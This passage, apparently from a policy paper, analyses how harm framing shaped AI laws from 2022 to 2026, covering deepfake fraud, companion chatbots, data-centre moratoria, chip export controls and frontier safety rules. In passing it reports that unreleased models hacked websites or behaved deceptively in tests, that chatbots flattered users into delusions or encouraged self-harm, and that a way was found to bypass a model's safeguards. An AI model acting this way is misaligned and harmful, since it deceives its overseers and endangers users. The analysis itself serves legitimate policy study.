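Criminal law took a similar approach. In 2025, Pennsylvania made it a felony to create a deepfake to defraud someone. That November, two members of Congress introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the maximum fines for fraud committed with AI. Both are use bans that add to the punishment for something already illegal.

Outside the United States, governments have relied more on banks. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's banks splitting the cost. Australia passed a law in 2025 that provides for anti-scam duties on banks, telecoms companies and online platforms. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks should refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as the bank, and that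 platforms that ignore scam reports should repay the banks. None of these measures depends on whether the fraudster used AI, and rising losses from ordinary scams would probably have led to them anyway. Fraud therefore supports the framing claim less than it first appears to. The rules apply late in the chain, as the claim predicts, but this may be because a bank can stop a payment that a model's developer usually never sees.

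Some proposed rules did cover developers. In February 2024 the FTC proposed making companies liable for supplying tools that they knew, or had reason to know, fraudsters were using to impersonate people, and it named AI platforms as a possible target. Newsroom America reports that when the agency returned to its impersonation rule in September 2026, it asked about how online platforms optimise advertisements. Tennessee went further in 2024 with a law that lets people sue the supplier of a tool whose main purpose is to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. That law protected musicians, who had the support of a powerful industry in the state.

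The EU does place one relevant duty on developers, who must mark the output of generative systems as machine-made in a form that computers can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older ones had to comply by 2 December. Phone companies might one day detect such marks in calls, but a person listening to a cloned voice cannot, and criminals can choose software that leaves no mark.

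### Companion chatbots

In disputes over companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, the victim is the user, and no criminal is using the company's product to harm them. The best-known complaints came from bereaved parents. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian brought a similar case against OpenAI in August 2025. Both lawsuits blamed a badly designed product, and legislators responded with product rules.

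New York was first, with a law that took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, has applied since January 2026. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- keep and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services;
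- remind users it knows to be children, every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing those children sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
- report each year to the state's suicide prevention office, from July 2027.

People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This makes the law stronger than its list of warnings suggests, because they can enforce it without waiting for a busy attorney general to act.

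SB 243's rules for children apply only if the operator knows that the user is a child, and the law does not require companies to check ages. This gives companies some reason not to find out. Another law from the same month, AB 1043, partly addresses this. From January 2027, operating systems and app stores must ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and pass an age range on to apps. A developer who receives the age range is then treated as knowing it.

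Washington and Oregon passed their own chatbot laws in the spring of 2026, both due to take effect in January 2027. They resemble California's law but regulate chatbot design more closely. Washington requires hourly reminders for children and prohibits techniques that manipulate them into staying, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. Both states allow private lawsuits. Illinois had already banned companies from offering therapy by AI in August 2025.

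Older consumer law also applies to chatbots. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### Child safety and control before release

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stronger bill about the same harm. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations or causing several other kinds of injury. An earlier draft would have created a state board to sort children's AI products by risk. The final version was still a severe release control, because no developer can currently show that a large language model is incapable of producing a given output. Newsom objected that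 the bill might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors.

SB 243 and AB 1064 are a better test of framing's effect than the deepfake bills Governor Newsom signed in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. The 2024 bills differed in both their frame and their cost to companies, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In 2025 he signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day, and both bills addressed the same harm to the same victims under the same frame. They differed in how much they would have demanded of companies. Technology companies had lobbied hard against AB 1064, while the legislature had removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 243. The child-safety frame got both bills to his desk, but cost and feasibility seem to have decided which became law.

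Others have used the same frame to ask for tests before release. In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general, including Republicans and Democrats, wrote to a dozen AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about chatbots that had flattered users into delusions or encouraged children to harm themselves. They asked the companies to test models for such behaviour before releasing them and to let independent auditors examine them. The letter had no legal force of its own, but these requests were close to what SB 1047 would have required for the risk of biological weapons.

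Federal proposals vary in the same way as the California bills. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. In Britain, ministers proposed in November 2025 to let approved organisations test whether image models can produce child abuse material. Such testing had been almost impossible because producing the material is a crime, even for a test. The proposal allowed testing before release but did not require it.

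Child safety gives supporters of release control victims whose parents can testify, which catastrophic risk does not. David Kessler's description of smoking as a "pediatric disease" had the same advantage in the tobacco debate. But a test for whether a chatbot encourages suicide would reveal little about whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid, and a company could pass it by keeping children off the service. Still, an agency with the staff and legal power to hold back a model for one reason could later do so for another, much as the FDA's 1938 safety review later expanded to cover effectiveness.

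### Consumer protection inside the laboratory

On 14 October 2026 the FTC used consumer law to ask Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, including some involving unreleased models. It sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for evidence. A spokesperson confirmed the inquiry, which had begun that summer and concerned possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, Curi reported for the news site Axios. The incidents that had alarmed the administration included cases in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

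The FTC's power rests on a 1914 law, later amended, against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something important. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that advertises careful safeguards while its models break into other people's computers might meet either definition. In this case, the consumer-protection frame, which normally leads to rules on labels and refunds, was applied to AI development, the development row of the grid.

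The FTC may have relied on consumer protection law for its inquiry without being motivated by consumer protection. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had just told AI companies to report such incidents immediately, and he has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe systems. Officials worried about powerful models had no federal licensing law to apply, so they used the statute they had, as Biden had used the Defense Production Act in 2023. Politics may also have played a part. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, notes that Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives, and an FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar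 demands.

So far the FTC has compelled only disclosure to the agency. It could go further, because it has previously made companies destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about facial recognition, to delete the algorithms it had built with their pictures. Anthropic told investors that the current inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But the FTC cannot license training or order every developer to run tests before release. A deception case also depends on what a company has promised, so the FTC's case is weaker against a developer that says little about safety.

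## Jobs, electricity bills and data centres, 2025–2026

Legislators could treat a fake nude as a misuse of AI and a chatbot that encourages self-harm as a defective product. Job losses fit neither description, because a model that does a bookkeeper's work is doing what its developer intended. Governments have responded to job losses mostly with mild rules for employers. They have acted more forcefully on the data centres where companies train and run AI models, but mainly because residents complained about electricity bills, water and land.

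### Layoffs and unfilled jobs

It is still unclear how many jobs AI has eliminated. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That total relies on companies' own explanations and omits jobs they left unfilled. By another count, employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

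The larger change may be in hiring. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict, according to a Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US report that Irwin and Brown describe in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent in relative terms, while that of experienced workers held steady.

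### Rules for employers and professions

Most of the responses so far apply to employers and service providers, or help the worker to adapt.

| Response | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of layoffs | New York asks employers who file mass-layoff notices whether AI or other automation played a part | In force since March 2025 |
| Reporting of layoffs | The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large American companies report AI's effects on their staffing | Proposed in November 2025 |
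| Limits on automated hiring and firing | Illinois bars employers from using AI that discriminates, and they must tell workers when they use AI in such decisions | In force since January 2026 |
| Limits on automated firing | California's SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Tasks reserved for licensed people | Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI | In force since August 2025 |
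| Protection of public jobs | New York bars state agencies from using AI to displace their employees | Signed in December 2024 |
| Retraining | The White House's AI Action Plan told the Labor Department to fund retraining for displaced workers | Federal policy since July 2025 |
| Taxes | Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies | Proposed in October 2025 |

In the first months after New York added its question, no employer reported that AI had contributed to its layoffs. Employers have little reason to admit this, and the form covers only layoffs, while much of the apparent damage is in hiring. The federal reporting bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would also ask companies how many jobs they had left unfilled because of AI.

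Rules on automated hiring and firing protect people from unfair decisions by software, but don't help people whose jobs software has taken over. Most of these rules came from an older concern about bias, which has since lost influence. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a near-total collapse of broad state protections against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's legislators, for example, greatly narrowed the law they passed in 2024.

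Laws that reserve tasks for licensed people come closer to protecting jobs. Nevada restricted AI therapy shortly before Illinois did, and Oregon barred AI systems from using the title of nurse. Legislators defended these laws as protection for patients, with good reason given the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. But the laws also protect the professions' income, and legislators with that aim would have written the same rules. The Illinois association of social workers supported that state's ban.

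Workers have won explicit job protection more easily from the government as an employer than from private industry. The Teamsters union campaigned for bills that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

Governments that respond to job loss with retraining treat it as what Stone would call an accident, since they expect workers to adapt and blame nobody. A tax on AI companies would make those who gain from the technology pay some of the cost, but no American government appears to have enacted one for this purpose. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, has suggested using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

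No American or European law appears to limit the development of AI models in order to protect jobs. The state rules for frontier developers that Brennen describes cover safety plans, incident reports, audits and whistleblowers. The claim about framing predicts this gap, but so does economics. Employers want tools that do work more cheaply, customers may benefit from them, and researchers still dispute how many jobs AI has cost. A legislator who wanted to help displaced workers would have reasons to try compensating them before limiting AI training, however the problem was framed.

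### Electricity rates, water and tax breaks

Complaints about electricity bills have led governments to restrict the construction of data centres that supply AI with computing power, even though bills are as ordinary a worry as lost jobs. For about fifteen years, American states did little about data centres except offer them tax breaks. In the first half of 2026 they enacted 28 data-centre laws, by Brennen's count, many of which gave the state more control over how companies build and run the sites. Both Republican and Democratic states passed such laws.

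The complaint about bills comes from how power companies recover their costs. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, so the local power company may have to build new lines, substations and power stations to supply it. Regulators normally let the company recover that spending from customers over many years. If regulators spread the cost across all customers, households pay part of it, and they pay more if the data centre closes early or uses less power than it asked for.

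Oklahoma's Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires power companies to charge very large users special rates that cover the cost of serving them, including any cost still unpaid when a customer leaves. New Jersey created a separate rate-setting process for data centres in July, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release by campaigners who wanted New York to act too.

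Several bills that would have required audits of energy or water use failed in 2025, but legislators passed other oversight measures in 2026. Alabama set up a process for its Public Service Commission to review contracts with very large power users. Idaho limited the sources from which data centres may buy cooling water. Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment, and Maine excluded data centres from a tax exemption for business equipment.

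None of these measures caps computing power. A company can still build a data centre if it pays the full rate, finds an approved source of water and does without the tax break.

### Local pauses and Maine's veto

Towns and counties have been stricter. By July 2026 local governments had adopted more than 100 temporary pauses on new data centres, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* (2026). A handful of cities had banned them permanently. In the November elections, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development, according to a J.P. Morgan count cited in Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026).

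These pauses show that everyday harms do not always lead to rules on products and uses. A better explanation is that governments regulate whatever seems closest to the harm. For a fake nude, that is the person who made it or the app they used. For higher electricity bills or noise, it is the data centre, which is also where companies train AI models. Legal powers affect the choice too, since a town council can refuse a building permit but cannot license a language model.

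Some opponents of data centres may care more about AI than about water. Cameron reports that fears about employment partly drive opposition to AI, and that in some election races data centres stood in for wider worries about the cost of living. Someone who fears for their job has no obvious agency to complain to, but a planning board will listen to an objection about noise. European opponents of GM crops had a similar reason to talk about allergies and butterflies. It is therefore hard to tell from the official reasons for a pause how much of its support comes from concern about AI itself.

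Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centres. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, her office said she considered a temporary moratorium appropriate because of how large data centres had affected the environment and electricity rates elsewhere. She would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project at a former mill in Jay.

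Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026) reports that Jay had struggled to replace the jobs it lost when the mill closed. The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto. Concern about jobs thus helped defeat the strongest limit on AI infrastructure that any state legislature had passed by then. Jobs are a concern nationally too. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, although the work ends when the buildings are finished.

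### New York after July 2026

New York's legislature passed its own moratorium in June. Governor Kathy Hochul had said the question should be left to local governments, but on 14 July she ordered a narrower pause without signing the bill. Her order stops state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts hospitals, research centres and educational institutions, and does not affect projects that already have permits to begin construction, as Hughes reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026).

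Hochul said that data centres threatened to raise bills and deplete natural resources. During the pause, officials are to write environmental standards and finish rules on how data centres must supply their own power. The state had four very large data centres operating and applications for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The head of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union objected that a moratorium would destroy well-paid union jobs.

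The legislature's bill, the *Responsible data center development act* (New York State Senate, 2026), would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts. It would also put large data centres in separate customer classes for electricity, gas and water, and require developers to hold a public hearing before getting a permit. The moratorium would expire after twelve months, but officials would have eighteen months to finish an environmental report.

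The bill closely follows the complaints about local harm. It requires the report to cover, among other things, greenhouse gases, the temperature of discharged water, lost farmland and noise up to half a mile from the site. Its definition of a data centre includes web hosting and video streaming support, so a site that stores films could face the same pause as one that trains frontier models. A legislator worried mainly about powerful AI would have had little reason to treat the two alike.

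Demand for stricter rules has continued since Hochul's order. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, had originally proposed a three-year pause and still wanted a longer one. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, spoke at a rally for it on 2 December. The bill was still on its way to the governor's desk, so New York had a temporary executive pause but no moratorium in statute.

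### The federal moratorium bills

On 25 March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause the construction and expansion of data centres nationwide. The pause would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that AI products are safe, that workers share in the gains, and that AI development does not harm communities or the environment.

The sponsors presented the bill as a limit on AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" for the safety of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez also blamed AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. When she introduced the House version in June, she cited government surveillance and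 sexual deepfakes, as her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports.

On the grid of point and force, the moratorium bill would be a temporary ban in the development row. Its sponsors justify it partly by deepfakes and lost jobs, the harms that were supposed to draw attention away from development. Concern about either harm can evidently lead a politician to propose a limit on computing power. However, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

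### Data-centre limits as development controls

State and local limits have probably done little so far to restrain what AI can do. They leave existing data centres running, and companies can often build in another state or country because training a model does not require a site near its users. Inside Climate News reports that the combined New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

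New York may matter more for future building than those figures suggest. Developers had applied to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid by May 2026, according to Linklaters. But they often apply in several places before choosing one, so many of those projects might never have gone ahead in New York anyway.

The size thresholds are also a poor match for the power of a model. A site just below Hochul's 50-megawatt limit, filled with Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about eight days. At the legislature's 20-megawatt limit, it would take about three weeks. These estimates assume that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed.

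Spending figures show no sign of a halt in the supply of computing power. Companies' worldwide capital spending on AI tops $1 trillion for 2026, and American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lichtenberg. But spending could stay high for a while even if companies ran short of places to install the equipment, so it is too early to rule out that many local refusals will affect supply later.

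A national pause would be harder to escape. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also make it harder for companies to move abroad, by restricting exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards (w.media, *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill*, 2026). Companies could still use their existing data centres and improve their models with better algorithms.

Many of the complaints also have remedies that allow more building. A company can pay for its own power lines, build its own power station or cool its machines with less fresh water. American weapons designers similarly answered the complaint about fallout by moving their nuclear tests underground. If New York finishes its rules on power supply and environmental standards, they could protect households from higher bills while letting companies add as much computing power as they can afford.

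## Cyberattacks, catastrophe and national security, 2022–2026

Since October 2022, the US federal government has restricted computing power in China through export controls on AI chips, which officials justified by military rivalry. These restrictions are much tighter than those local governments have imposed at home by refusing data centres. Fears of cyberattacks and mass-casualty disasters have since led to state laws on frontier developers, a presidential order, and a short-lived federal directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models. These measures act earlier than bans on fake nudes, but most of those that apply to American developers require little of them.

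| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Point of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Law since October 2022 | Sellers of AI chips to China and some other countries | Development, abroad only | Approval, often refused |
| AI Overwatch Act, in the annual defence bill | Proposed | The same sellers | Development, abroad only | Ban for at least 18 months |
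| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Development and release | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, starts in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Development and release | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in spring 2026 | Frontier developers | Development and release | Disclosure and, it appears, audits |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force | Federal agencies | Release | Voluntary for developers |
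| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June | Anthropic | Release | Approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Development and release | Disclosure, audits and emergency bans |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Frontier developers | Development | Ban |

### Chip exports and rivalry with China

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. Officials said that China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Developers train frontier models on thousands of these chips.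 The department normally refused the licences, so Chinese developers faced a near-ban on buying the main input to AI development.

By contrast, the same administration's October 2023 order only required American developers to report the training of very large models. The rivalry frame explains why officials chose near-prohibition abroad and disclosure at home better than the technology's danger does, since a model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever a company trains it. If the harm is China getting ahead, American progress is part of the remedy. But existing law favoured the same choice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department demand licences for exports of sensitive technology, while no federal statute let officials license AI training at home.

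The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with connections to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, soon got around it by offering Chinese customers the A800, which was as powerful as its A100 chip but had slower connections. A year later, the department changed the rule to cover such chips.

Competition with China has also been a reason to loosen controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to many countries and controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal that May and said it had "stifled American innovation". In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200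 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had argued that Chinese developers who buy American chips stay dependent on American technology. The rivalry frame can justify both selling chips and withholding them, so it can't by itself explain why controls were loosened. Nvidia's commercial interest probably explains a good part of it.

By July 2026 the bureau that runs the controls had not added anyone to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to research that S&P Global (2026) cites. Congress, meanwhile, has been pushing for tighter controls. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to put three export measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last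 lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three such bills.

The main proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the ban has good prospects, but it is not yet law. The Commerce Department has also used its own authority, issuing an interim rule in November to close a loophole in the chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

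These rules are the strictest controls on AI development in American law, but they apply to foreigners, and none of them limits what an American company may train.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 applies to American developers. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

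A large developer must publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the law's core requirement. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model designs a biological weapon or attacks a power grid. The plan must also explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft. The law protects employees who raise concerns and requires developers to report serious incidents, as Center Forward (2026) notes. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

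The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law defines as a large developer. More importantly, each company decides how much risk it will accept. California can penalise a large developer that publishes no plan, misstates the risks or breaks its own plan, but it cannot order the company to write a stricter plan or hold back a model.

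SB 1047 would have given the state more power than SB 53 does. The two bills had the same author, governor and much the same aim, but SB 53 omits the earlier bill's conditional ban on release, annual audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The catastrophe frame was enough to produce a law aimed at the largest developers, but it did not determine how demanding the law would be. That seems to have depended on Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the companies' opposition to it.

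New York's RAISE Act became weaker in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

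Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal proposals of June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Brennen's survey of state frontier rules includes audits among their requirements. The audit requirement appears to come from Illinois, because California and New York do not require an outside audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign rules and finds that governments still disagree about definitions and scope, details that have often blocked legislation.

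### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in their own software. No law required this restriction. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the announcement, most noticeably among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws.

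The administration had arrived "openly dismissive of AI safety policies", according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A former federal official told the site that the administration had opposed guardrails so loudly that it had no better term for the model testing and safeguards it now wanted. Cybersecurity probably gave officials a way to support such tests without adopting the language of AI safety, which they associated with Biden.

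In May the White House prepared an order under which developers could give the government up to 90 days to study a new model before releasing it to the public. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would have run classified evaluations. Testers in sectors such as finance and health care would also have had access. Trump postponed the order hours before its planned announcement. He told reporters that he disliked parts of it and worried that it could harm American companies competing with China.

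He signed a revised order on 2 June. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains how it works. The NSA's director decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days, and may give early access to "trusted partners" chosen with officials. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that developers can refuse to take part, and that those who do take part still decide when to release their models.

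The draft was also voluntary, according to CyberScoop's sources, so the argument about China may have kept a mandatory system from being added, but it did not replace one. David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, who is still influential, secured a voluntary framework and the 30-day limit while others pushed for mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. He and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pushed for the sentence on licensing.

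The revision is good evidence that framing affected the order, because it cut the government's access by two-thirds in less than two weeks, while the models' hacking ability had not diminished. Campbell wanted researchers to identify the people who carry an idea into policymaking, and Sacks is an obvious candidate here. But Trump also disliked the earlier version and, according to DW, had argued since the start of his term that too much regulation would weaken the country against China. The force of that argument is hard to separate from the influence of the man making it, who had close ties to the technology industry.

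The order's coverage also reflects the cybersecurity frame. The classified tests measure a model's hacking abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. California's law, by contrast, lists biological weapons among the main risks it addresses.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two models without using that order. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in its American offices, access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts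 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter.

The rule formally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide.

The department relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 export law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials privately inform a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had often used these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to restrict chip exports to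 China, according to Just Security. In August 2022 it used one to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips there, weeks before it published the October rule.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier releases. But it also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair statutory process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its evidence.

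On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added cybersecurity safeguards. The restrictions had therefore worked as a strong release control, because the government kept a model off the market until its developer changed it. Neither the deepfake laws nor the state frontier laws had given any American official the power to do this.

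The Commerce Department probably had no power over remote access either. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

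The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review considers this argument weak. A skilled programmer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The regulation about military intelligence also names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

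The episode is mixed evidence about framing. National security language gave officials a power they lacked under consumer or product law. The directive was a rule about foreigners because the available statute concerned exports, though someone worried mainly about the model's hacking ability would have had little reason to exempt American hackers. The choice of Fable is harder to explain. If other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, the harm alone does not explain why the directive restricted one company's products.

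In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether officials had tested every model against the same standard, and whether the department had followed the review process that the export law requires. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that the department's letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. According to S&P Global, he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call.

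### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government also delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

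OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want this kind of government access to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026).

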